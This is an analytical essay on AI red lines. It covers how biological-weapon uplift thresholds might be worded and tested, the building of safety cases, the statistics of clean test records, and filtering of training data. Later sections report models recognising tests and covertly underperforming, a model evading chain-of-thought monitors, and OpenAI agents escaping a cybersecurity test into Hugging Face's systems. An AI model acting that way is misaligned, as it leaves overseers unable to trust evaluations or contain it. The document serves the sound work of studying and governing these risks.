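AI companies have already had to write something like the biological rule, because their safety policies specify the abilities that call for stronger safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares three companies' wordings. Anthropic's lower threshold is a model that could "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI's is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's is uplift to "low to medium resourced actors" that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale".

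These sound alike, but a tester would have to make further choices before applying any of them. The fullest attempt to make those choices is *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, by Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights. It measures uplift only for non-experts and uses public tools as the comparison.

The drafters must first decide whose ability the rule covers. For biology, Gupta and colleagues recruited people who had passed at least one college-level course in a subject such as microbiology but had no life sciences degree. Anterola and colleagues distinguish four levels of attacker: a novice with basic science, someone with roughly a master's degree, an expert team with doctorates and a laboratory, and a state programme. A rule about novices would permit a model that is useful only to experts,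 who are more likely to succeed. Testing a rule about state programmes would be nearly impossible because a developer cannot recruit one for a study. A state with its own specialists may also gain little from a chatbot.

The kind of help that matters also depends on the attacker's skill. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes wider access to known biological threats from help in creating new ones. Novices mostly need access to known threats. An expert team may already have that access, so a rule for experts has to focus on help in creating new threats.

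A rule about uplift also needs a baseline. If the baseline is having no tools, almost any model that knows some biology would break the rule, as would a library. Gupta and colleagues compared their model with an ordinary internet search. A rule could also compare each new model with those already on the market, but then small increases can compound. If ten successive models each raise an attacker's chance of success by 10% over the last, the chance grows 2.6-fold, although none exceeds a limit of, say, 15% per model.

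OpenAI's fixed date of 2021 prevents this. But a law with a fixed date would seem stranger every year, because it could forbid a new model that helps attackers less than several free ones do. A fixed date is also awkward to test against, since testers can't give volunteers the internet as it was in 2021.

Words such as "significant", "meaningful" and "material" are too vague to define how much uplift is too much. Gupta and colleagues set two conditions. The difference between people with and without the model must be statistically significant, and it must be at least 10% of the scale, or ten percentage points when experts estimate the chance of success. The size condition is necessary because a large enough trial can find a statistically significant difference that is too small to matter.

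Another approach is to set the limit as a ratio. Anthropic, for example, has used a doubling of scores as a warning sign in its own trials. The choice between a ratio and a fixed amount makes a great difference for rare events. A model that raises someone's chance of success from one in a million to three in a million breaks a rule against doubling but stays within a limit of ten percentage points. Raising the chance from 30% to 45% is far more dangerous, yet it breaks only the ten-point limit.

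The rule must also specify which parts of the task count. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of succeeding at each. The effect of a model's help depends on the stage. Suppose a simpler task has three stages, and an attacker has an 80% chance of succeeding at planning but only a 5% chance at each of two practical stages. The overall chance is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.2%. A model that makes planning certain to succeed raises this to only 0.25%, while one that raises the chance at one practical stage to 50% raises it to 2%.

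For this reason, Anterola and colleagues would require the uplift to be concentrated at the stages where physical obstacles and practical skill currently stop people. A rule against help with any stage would prohibit far more models, since current models already do about as well on planning questions as the tests can measure. But the practical stages may become easier as laboratories become more automated. There is also sometimes more than one way through a stage, so an estimate based on a single route will be too low.

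Finally, the rule can cover either the model's behaviour or its abilities. When Gupta and colleagues tested a model before its release, it gave material uplift for radiological weapons. The company added training to counter this and updated its content filter, and the model then passed the same tests. That might satisfy a rule about behaviour, but a rule about abilities would also require the company to show that the training had removed the knowledge rather than taught the model to withhold it.

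### Three draft wordings

Different answers to these questions produce very different laws. The table shows three possible drafts and whether each would prohibit three imaginary products: a chatbot that can provide dangerous biological information but reliably refuses to, the same chatbot released as a free download, and a biological design tool that only specialists can operate.

| Draft | Refusing chatbot | Same chatbot, free to download | Specialist design tool |
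|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction draft: no model may be able to give expert-level instruction in making a biological weapon. | Yes | Yes | No, because it does not instruct anyone |
| Novice draft: no model may, as released, double a beginner's chance of making a biological weapon, compared with an internet search. | No | Only if testers may remove the refusals first | No, because beginners cannot use it |
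| Expert draft: no model may be able to help a trained team significantly in making a biological weapon worse than any past pandemic. | Only if it knows things that help specialists | Only if it knows things that help specialists | Yes, if it helps with such a weapon |

The wording of a prohibition can determine whether a real model is allowed. In the biological part of the study by Gupta and colleagues, experts rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's or better in 19% of cases, above the study's cut-off of 10%. But participants who had the model did not produce materially better plans than those with a search engine. With that cut-off, the instruction draft would have prohibited this model, while a novice draft that used the study's measure of uplift would have permitted it.

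The expert draft resembles Anthropic's upper threshold for biological weapons, whose wording has already caused difficulties. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic conceded in its April 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.7 that, under a literal reading of the threshold, "many models already" give significant help to people working on novel weapons. Anthropic thought this reading did not reflect the risks it had in mind and said it would probably revise the wording. A company can revise its own policy, but a regulator cannot rewrite a statute, as the FDA found with the Delaney clause.

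None of the three drafts is enough on its own. A legislature would probably need both the novice and the expert drafts, with "significantly" replaced by a stated amount. For models that people can download, it would also need to delete "as released" and require testers to try to remove the model's refusals. The company in the example would then have to measure how much its model helps novices and trained teams.

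### The more concrete the line, the further it drifts

Even the novice draft cannot be tested directly, because no researcher can let volunteers try to make a weapon. Gupta and colleagues instead had 527 non-experts write attack plans, some with the model and some without. Experts who did not know which plans were written with the model graded them for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success. The study therefore measured the quality of plans, not whether people could make a weapon. The researchers acknowledge that the experts' estimates are projections and that this limitation is unavoidable.

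One of the study's secondary measures is much easier to apply but much less closely tied to the outcome. It classified a conversation as technical instruction if at least one of the model's replies contained both a word such as "steps" and a word such as "gram". A cake recipe would meet this test, so it is unsurprising that at least 96% of the model-assisted plans in every field did.

Exam scores have a similar weakness. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sets one of its warning lines, or "yellow lines", at human experts' performance on two tests of troubleshooting laboratory procedures. The experts' average error rate was 41.3%. Anyone with the test questions can check whether a model has crossed that line, but a model that can find the mistake in a written procedure may still be unable to guide a beginner through a real procedure.

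Reviewers of company policies still keep asking for more numbers. *Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* sets its threshold at a model that gives a non-expert "material uplift" and enables them to "reliably produce and deploy" a CBRN weapon. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Amazon 25% on how well it quantified its thresholds. Without numbers, a developer can decide what "material" means after seeing its own results.

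Anterola and colleagues looked for a numerical biological threshold close to the outcome and concluded that nobody can set one yet. It would require a test that covers the whole of an attack, that current models have not already mastered, and that experts across the field accept, and they found none that met all three requirements. Cyberattack researchers can watch models try to break into practice networks and compare the results with records of real crimes, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is almost nothing to compare a prediction with.

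AI researchers see the same problem in the automation of AI research. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, conducted in August and September 2025, about AI systems that could take over AI research. The fear is that each generation of these systems would design a better one until people lost control of the process. Eleven participants worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they were split on whether red lines were a good way to address it.

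Even supporters saw practical difficulties. The main one, as a forecasting researcher described it, is that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the feared explosion in AI abilities. A model could reach a given score on a programming test without setting off such an explosion. "Autonomous self-improvement" is closer to the fear, but nobody knows exactly how to measure it. Others worried that a line could be set so early that it blocked useful work, or too late to be useful. A former employee of a leading company described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", because a crude rule is at least transparent. Five participants clearly preferred transparency measures, such as compulsory reporting, to fixed limits.

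The study is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe. Of the 182 people invited, 25 took part, and ten of those came through personal contacts or recommendations. One author devised the categories for the answers, and an AI model sorted participants into the positions shown in the paper's charts. The paper concludes that researchers were sceptical of red lines, which overstates its finding that they were split. The interviewers also defined a red line as a limit that should trigger "a big response" by developers or governments, so participants were not judging a rule that requires proof before release. But the forecaster's argument does not depend on how many people share it.

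Anterola and colleagues propose a very concrete line for automated AI research, which makes it a good test of the argument. A company crosses the line when a model causes AI progress to run at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months. They measure progress with an index that combines scores from many tests of AI ability. Between November 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's best score on its version of the index rose from 145 to 161 in 134 days, with the arrival of Claude Mythos Preview. That is 43.6 points a year, about 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4. To cross the line in the same period, the score would have had to rise by about 30 points instead of 16.

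Anyone with the scores can repeat this calculation and get the same answer, so the line is clear. But, as the forecaster predicted, it has drifted from the outcome it was meant to capture. The score could rise faster because a company bought more chips, even if AI did none of the research. The line also detects an acceleration only after it has happened, so it could work as an alarm, but a developer could not use it to prove before training a model that no runaway process would follow.

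The drift is worse for some red lines than for others. With self-replication, testers can observe an unauthorised copy, which is almost the same as the act people fear, so drafters lose little by being precise. With biological weapons, a plan that graders score highly is still very far from an epidemic. Regulators can allow for this by setting the testable line well short of the outcome, just as speed limits forbid fast driving to prevent crashes, but they would then prohibit some models that would never have helped anyone make a weapon.

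### Lists that never end

A different complaint is that no list of forbidden cases can be complete. Lee (2026), in *PRISM Risk Signal Framework*, argues that a rule about specific outputs has to cover every dangerous request in every phrasing and context, and that developers add new cases only after someone has discovered or imagined them. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) makes the related argument that each new filter covers a little more of what a system can do, but the system's abilities also change, so filters designed for its earlier abilities will miss some of the new ones.

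The difficulty of listing every possible request is a stronger objection to tests than to outcome-based prohibitions. The rule "No model may enable a person to make a biological weapon" already covers every request, however it is phrased, but a developer who has to show compliance can test only some of them.

Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, proposes a single general principle instead of a list. It would forbid AI systems to act outside their authority in ways that gravely harm human life, dignity or basic rights, or that evade legitimate human control. Ahn concedes that nobody can apply words like "harm" and "human control" mechanically, and would break the principle down into rules for each sector. This produces another list, but its items are easier to check than the principle. For example, a business agent must not send money to outside accounts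 without explicit authorisation or delete the records that auditors rely on.

Ahn proposes a separate program that examines each action before it takes effect and allows, holds or blocks it. This suits payments and file deletions, which are distinct events. It is much less suited to the biological example, where the action is a paragraph of text and the program would have to judge whether it enables anyone to make a weapon. Ahn reports no working version or test results.

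*The Two Boundaries* proposes instead that developers build each system with rules that cover everything it can do, so that nobody has to anticipate each way of misusing it. A regulator would then need to check how the system is built more than how it answers a list of questions. That might be easier for an agent with a fixed set of tools than for a language model, which can produce almost any text.

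Lee proposes testing models for dangerous priorities rather than dangerous answers. Lee had seven models choose repeatedly between pairs of values, kinds of evidence and sources of information, and collected about 397,000 choices. Lee treats 27 patterns of choices as warning signs. One is ranking power among the top five of ten values, though all seven models ranked it ninth or tenth. Another is choosing security at least 95% of the time when it is one of the two options, which one model did.

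These tests are easy to run and repeat, but they measure the prohibited outcome even less directly than a biology exam does. Lee acknowledges that researchers still need to show whether a model's choices between values predict what it does in ordinary use. The cut-offs also come from the same seven models, so they identify unusual models rather than dangerous ones. A model could have faultless priorities on this measure and still explain a pathogen to someone who claimed to be a vaccine researcher. Lee presents the method as a complement to testing specific cases.

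The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 suggests a more practical answer, which is to combine a general rule with lists. The treaty prohibits any toxic chemical unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Separate lists determine what countries must declare and what inspectors may visit. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, the lists did not include it, but the general prohibition already applied. Member states added Novichok agents to the lists the following year.

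An AI law could copy this arrangement by prohibiting the outcome in general terms and publishing tests that regulators update as they learn. A developer would know which tests its model had to pass. But passing them would not prove that the model complied with the general prohibition, so regulators would still have to decide how strongly good results count as evidence of compliance.

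## How much can testing and structured argument show?

Suppose a legislature has banned any model that doubles a novice's chance of making a biological weapon, and a regulator has published tests for developers to run. The regulator still needs a way to reach a decision from the results. Companies in some dangerous industries provide one by writing a safety case, which argues from evidence that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Six British industries use them, according to *Safety Cases*. AI researchers took up the idea much later, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still calls the debate about it "nascent".

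### How to build a safety case

In a safety case, the developer has to explain why its evidence means that the risk is low enough. Good test results or a record of following best practice are not a safety case without that explanation. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, add that reviewers should assume a system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise, which puts the burden of proof on the developer.

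*Safety Cases* sets out six steps. The company in the biological example would first describe what it wants to release, including the filters that check the model's answers and the staff who review suspicious conversations. It would also say who may use the model and for how long. A chatbot that anyone can use through a website for the next year needs a different argument from the same model offered as a free download.

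Next, the company names the outcomes it must rule out. "The model will not cause a catastrophe" is too vague to argue about, so the company replaces it with specific events, such as a novice making a biological weapon with the model's help. Under an outcome-based prohibition, much of this step is already done because the law names the event.

The company then justifies its assumptions about the setting. Its filters are useless if a thief can copy the model and run it without them, so the company needs evidence that its computers are secure. If business customers are allowed to retrain the model, the company also needs some reason to believe they will obey the terms of service.

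After that, the company divides the system into parts small enough to analyse, such as one copy of the model together with its filter. It looks for ways each part could cause the forbidden outcome alone, and argues that each of these ways is sufficiently unlikely. Finally, it does the same for combinations of parts, because two conversations that are harmless separately may together give someone what the filter would have blocked in a single conversation.

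Engineers usually draw the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. They can also give each claim a probability and combine these into an estimate of the total risk. The regulator must decide how low that estimate has to be. *Safety Cases* gives 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe while the system is in use. The sample case by Buhl and colleagues requires the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people to be below 1 in 10 million a year.

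### Inability and safeguards

A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause the outcome, or that safeguards will stop it.

An inability argument begins with a red team, a group that looks for ways to misuse the company's model. The red team lists strategies a user might follow if the model had no restrictions. Since nobody can test these by making a weapon, the team designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the real strategies. The company then trains the model specifically to do these tasks (fine-tuning) and shows that the model still fails.

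This is only convincing if the extra training would have brought out the ability had it been there. The developer must also show that the model will remain incapable throughout the release, and that its red team is roughly as inventive as real attackers. The last condition is hard to meet because users write software around a model, called scaffolding, that lets it use tools or check its own work. No red team will find the best scaffolding for every task. Buhl and colleagues leave a margin in their sample case for a year of better scaffolding and prompting, and for extra training with more than a tenth of the original computing power. Once outsiders exceed that margin, the developer has to write a new case.

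An inability argument can justify even a free download, but it stops working when a model becomes capable enough to do the tasks.

In an argument from safeguards, the company accepts that the model might be able to help a weapon-maker but tries to show that nobody can get that help. *Safety Cases* divides these arguments into control, which relies on measures around the model such as filters and monitoring, and trustworthiness, which relies on the model's own behaviour, including its resistance to jailbreaks. A company worried about misuse would normally use both. For control, the company should assume that some users will use the best strategy available to them, and have the red team try those strategies with every safeguard on.

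To argue that a model is trustworthy, the company has to show that the good behaviour it saw in tests will continue after release. It may not, because users collectively spend far more effort looking for jailbreaks than testers do. Some very rare inputs may also make the model misbehave. Tests would probably miss these, but millions of users would eventually find them.

*Safety Cases* expects developers to argue first that their models are unable to cause a catastrophe, and to rely on safeguards as models improve. Much later, developers might have to defer to AI advisers they had already shown to be trustworthy. The paper rates sixteen arguments on practicality, strength and how well they would apply to very powerful systems, and gives none full marks on all three.

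### A short case for the biological rule

The company's main claim might be that, for one year, its chatbot will not double a novice's chance of making a biological weapon, compared with using an internet search. The table outlines an argument for this claim.

| Supporting claim | Possible evidence | What could make the claim false |
|---|---|---|
| Routes: the company knows the ways in which a novice could get useful help. | A list from outside biologists and government weapons experts | A route that nobody listed |
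| Inability: even without safeguards, the model does not help novices enough to break the rule. | Trials in which novices do harmless laboratory work with and without the model | Volunteers who use the model less skilfully than a determined attacker would |
| Safeguards: novices cannot get past the refusals, filters and account bans, and cannot obtain the model without them. | Attacks by paid red teams, and a security audit | A new jailbreak, or theft of the model |
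| Monitoring: the company will notice if any of these claims stops being true, and will withdraw the model in time. | Practice drills, and rewards for people who report jailbreaks | A jailbreak that its users keep secret |

The company needs both the claims about routes and monitoring, but only one of the other two, because the safeguards matter little if the model is unable to help. Suppose a reviewer is 90% confident in the model's inability to help and 90% confident in the safeguards. If errors in the two claims are unrelated, the chance that both are false is 1%. If the reviewer is also 95% confident in each of the remaining claims, the chance that the whole argument is sound is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about 89%.

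This does not mean there is an 11% chance of a weapon, because a harmless model can have a bad safety case. But the company has the burden of proof, so a regulator who wanted 99% confidence would refuse the release. The errors may also be related. A red team that overlooks a clever way of using the model when it tests inability will probably overlook it again when it tests the safeguards.

### Safety cases or detailed rules?

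Regulators in several industries once relied mainly on detailed design rules. Buhl and colleagues explain that major accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on this approach, because it did not encourage companies to comprehensively assess the safety of their systems. A company that met every rule had little reason to look for dangers the rules missed. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, a British inquiry recommended that operators submit a safety case for each installation in the North Sea.

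Safety cases suit a regulator best when the developer understands the system better than the regulator does, and when the technology changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. Both are true of AI. If the law required a filter to block 99% of the questions on an official list, developers would train their filters on that list, and new kinds of question would soon make the list obsolete. A safety case lets the developer choose the most suitable method for its own model, as an outcome-based prohibition is meant to do.

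Detailed rules are better where engineers already agree on the danger and the remedy, as they do about fire exits in cinemas. Rules are also easier to check and to apply equally to all companies. A regulator can combine rules with arguments, for example by fixing how companies must protect a model from theft but asking for an argument about uplift. *Safety Cases* recommends starting with loose guidelines and turning them into firm standards where appropriate.

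The main danger of a safety case is that it reassures people without making anything safer. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found in his 2009 review that it had missed the key dangers. Many people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because of its long service record, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

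Much therefore depends on who judges the case. Buhl and colleagues describe a process in which the developer writes the case, an independent party reviews it, and a board or regulator decides. Sometimes a regulator both reviews and decides. *Safety Cases* proposes that evaluators also consider a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous. Auditors would keep investigating after approval and could revoke it. For the biological rule, the review would need people who understand language models and people with access to secret knowledge about weapons, and few regulators employ both.

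### The arithmetic of a clean test

Most of the evidence in a safety case for a language model comes from tests, and simple statistics limit how much they can show. Suppose the company asks n questions and gets no harmful answers. If the model gives a harmful answer with probability p each time, and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)^n

The company can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of p that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest remaining value is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

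| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

Proving a lower failure rate takes many more trials than proving the same rate with higher confidence. About 3,000 trials without a failure are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.1%. Raising the confidence to 99% takes about 4,600 trials, while lowering the rate to 0.01% at 95% confidence takes about 30,000.

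With enough computers, a company could ask its model 3 billion questions in a few weeks. Judging the answers would be much harder. Experts spending a minute on each answer would need 50 million hours, or about 25,000 years of full-time work for one person. A second model could grade the answers, but the company would then have to show that the grader almost never misses a harmful answer.

The company's actual record isn't clean, because its biologists disagree about whether a handful of answers were harmful. If it asked 3,000 questions and five of the answers were harmful, the highest plausible failure rate is about 0.35%, or 3.5 times the 0.1% it would be if all five were harmless. The trials also may not be independent. If the company wrote 100 questions and rephrased each 30 times, it may have learned little more than from 100 questions, which support only the claim that the failure rate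 is below 3%.

An AI company could instead try multiplying the failure rates of separate parts, as aircraft engineers do. Suppose ten people a year seriously try to make a weapon with the chatbot, the safeguards stop 99% of them, and one in 1,000 of the rest succeeds because of the model's help. The expected number of successes is 10 × 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000 a year. That is a thousand times the limit in the sample case by Buhl and colleagues (assuming each success kills at least 1,000 people). Aircraft engineers also have measurements for most of their parts, but nobody knows how many people will try to make a weapon.

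### Attackers choose their questions

All these figures assume that users ask questions much like the testers' and do not keep trying until one works, which is not true of someone who wants a weapon.

Retrying is enough to spoil the calculation. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts is

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

If a company runs 3,000 tests without a failure, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. It can't rule out a rate close to that, at which an attacker who made 3,000 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with the same confidence that an attacker with 1,000 attempts has at most a 5% chance, the company would need to establish a failure rate of about 1 in 20,000 or lower, which takes some 58,000 tests without a failure. For 100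 such attackers to have at most a 5% chance between them, it would need nearly 6 million.

Real attackers are more likely to find failures than random testing is, because they choose their inputs and learn from each refusal. A model might fail on only one in a billion randomly chosen questions and still be unsafe if an attacker can work out which one. Once somebody finds a jailbreak, it may work nearly every time, and other people can copy it. The useful measure is therefore how much skilled work it takes to find a jailbreak.

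Suppose a red team of 50 people spends 100 hours each on the model and finds no jailbreak. By the same arithmetic, the company can claim with 95% confidence that people of similar skill would find fewer than three in every 5,000 hours. At that rate, the public could still find up to 600 in a million hours of trying.

Safeguards can help by limiting retries. Suppose the company also has a 1% chance of detecting each attempt and banning the account. An attacker with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt is then about ten times as likely to lose the account as to succeed, so the overall chance of success falls to around 9%. An attacker who can open ten accounts has a 61% chance, so the company has good reason to check customers' identities. Bans don't work for a model that people can download, because the company cannot stop them from retrying on their own computers.

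Someone who jailbreaks a model is still far from having a weapon, because the model's answer may be wrong and the practical stages remain difficult. This is why the company argues that the model is incapable of causing the harm as well as that its safeguards work, but tests of inability also have weaknesses.

### Why tests can mislead

A test can badly underestimate a model's ability if the testers don't know how to bring it out. In 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 solved 17.7% of a set of arithmetic problems. When they added the words "Let's think step by step", it solved 78.7%.

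Fine-tuning is meant to protect against such surprises. *Safety Cases* describes supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on worked examples of the task, as the best method for showing inability. If a model still fails after training on many good examples, it probably can't do the task, at least with the strategies in those examples. Failure after reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and reward, is weaker evidence because the model may never have had a success to learn from. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* advises regulators to leave a margin of safety for uncertainties like these, but nobody knows how large it should be to cover techniques that don't exist yet.

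A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Volkswagen deliberately exploited the same weakness in emissions testing by programming diesel cars to detect official tests and run cleanly during them. On the road, some of the cars produced up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deception, published a study of covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly in a test. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a set of rules against such behaviour before it acted. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. A model took fewer covert actions when the researchers made it more aware that it might be tested, and more when they made it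 less aware. The researchers could not rule out that the improvement came partly from the model recognising the tests.

If a model can tell when it is being tested, a clean record shows only how it behaves when it thinks someone is checking. More tests of the same kind do not help, because they could all share the flaw. The problem is most serious for red lines on deception and self-replication, which concern what a model does when it believes nobody is watching. It matters less for refusals, since a real request for help with a weapon looks much like a tester's request. But it could undermine a claim that a model lacks dangerous abilities in biology, if the model hid what it knew.

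Testers have been able to look for such behaviour in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. A plan to fail a test may appear there. In 2024 *Safety Cases* rated arguments that rely on this reasoning among the best available, together with monitoring.

They have since become weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on September 3, reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage that testers had asked for.

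These results show what Astra can do, but not that it does so unprompted. OpenAI stresses that they come largely from tests in which it told the model to hide, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. It also found no sign that Astra was concealing messages inside ordinary-looking text, so the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Even so, a company that wants to prove that its model lacks a capability can no longer rely on a clean chain of thought to show that the model was trying.

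### Can developers make the case today?

The OECD post on global red lines concludes that developers of current language models probably could not prove that their models comply. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports that David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's major launches before he resigned, similarly argued that current tests cannot guarantee that models will behave safely after release.

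If proof means near certainty against determined attackers, they are right, since neither the statistics nor the available arguments come close to that for a capable model. A regulator with a lower standard could still accept some cases. The developer of a small model that knows almost no biology could make a convincing inability argument. Developers may also be able to remove dangerous knowledge by filtering the training data, or use mathematical proof for parts of a system. The OECD post's conclusion is most troubling for the most capable models, whose developers are increasingly unable to argue from inability and do not yet have adequate safeguards to rely on instead.

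OpenAI moved towards requiring such arguments in 2026. That July, a large group of its AI agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, says that "structured safety documentation" should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. This position is compatible with the OECD post's, because OpenAI wants developers to write down their best argument before they train a model further but does not claim that the argument will be proof.

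The guidelines also address a different danger from the biological rule. They cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's release, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A developer would have to argue that its model will not misbehave or escape during training, with evidence on how the training discourages cheating, how well the computers contain the model, and whether monitors would catch bad behaviour. Developers should measure how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels at which this blocks further progress. The automated graders that reward a model should not see its chain of thought, because that could teach the model to hide its intentions.

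OpenAI's rules for judging the argument resemble the trial that *Safety Cases* proposed. Another employee must look for flaws in the case and write a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team must respond. A head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any of them can veto the training run, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. If someone discovers a flaw that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, the company must be ready to pause every affected run immediately.

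The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the guidelines but wanted the board and technical staff to have vetoes too. He doubted that following all the guidelines would give a developer an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, partly because he distrusts arguments that list possible dangers one by one. The claim about routes in the biological case has the same weakness.

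OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its process by November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Failed attempts are much better evidence of containment than an engineer's assurance, although they show only that these particular models failed to break out. The company says it relies heavily on containment during research because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" (alignment means that a model behaves as people intend). Its internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

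Some outsiders can now examine part of the evidence. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four research organisations, including Apollo Research. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months testing four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its published reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may say how the missing material affects its conclusions, but readers could still be unable to check the claims.

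OpenAI's leaders have since proposed that all developers show they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability. At the first level, developers would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report on the proposal, notes that it leaves open how these limits would be enforced and what role governments would have. Until those questions are settled, a developer whose reviewers disagree about its safety case, like the company in the biological example, can still decide for itself whether the case is good enough.

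## Can a model be built so that it cannot produce the outcome?

In a safety case, developers start from a finished model and argue that its dangers are under control. Stuart Russell thinks they should address safety earlier, while designing the system. In a talk to safety researchers, *AI: What If We Succeed?* (Russell, 2024), he compared making an existing AI system safe to receiving an alien spaceship and having to make whatever is inside it safe for humanity. He wants developers to build AI that is safe from the start, using parts they understand and combining them in ways they can analyse, as engineers do with aircraft. This approach is called safety by construction.

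Russell expects red lines to force the change because they require what he calls high-confidence statements, and he thinks nobody can make such statements about the technology companies have chosen. He illustrated this with an invented history of aviation in which companies breed giant birds to carry passengers. The birds eat the passengers or drop them in the ocean, so the regulator asks the breeders for proof of safety. Breeders who could not provide it would have to start building aeroplanes.

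The aeroplane analogy assumes that there is an alternative to today's chatbots, but Russell admitted that a replacement is "still some distance away". One of his candidates is a formal oracle, a program that only chooses the next mathematically correct step in solving a problem. It could not lie, because it could only return true consequences of the information people gave it. But true statements can be dangerous, and an oracle's correct reasoning about pathogens might help someone make a weapon.

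Most researchers have looked for ways to build the constraint into language models, or into the software around them.

### Removing dangerous material from the training data

A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by deleting the relevant material before training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training, also called weights), which is small by current standards. Software flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of biological terms. The strictest version of the filter discarded all the flagged documents, about 8% of the total. In a milder version, a small AI model reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

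The researchers then gave the models multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless biology that overlaps with what a weapon-maker would need to know. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original test, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In the harder of the two test formats, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no measurable loss of general knowledge.

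The filtered models also withstood further training on related material for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas such training had typically undone earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps. That much text is still less than 0.06% of what the models originally trained on.

Deleting whole documents from the training data can remove useful text, because a document may contain only one dangerous paragraph. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Deleting whole documents was much less effective, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing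 power. Both methods worked better on larger models, which is encouraging, but the largest commercial models are far bigger than any in the experiment.

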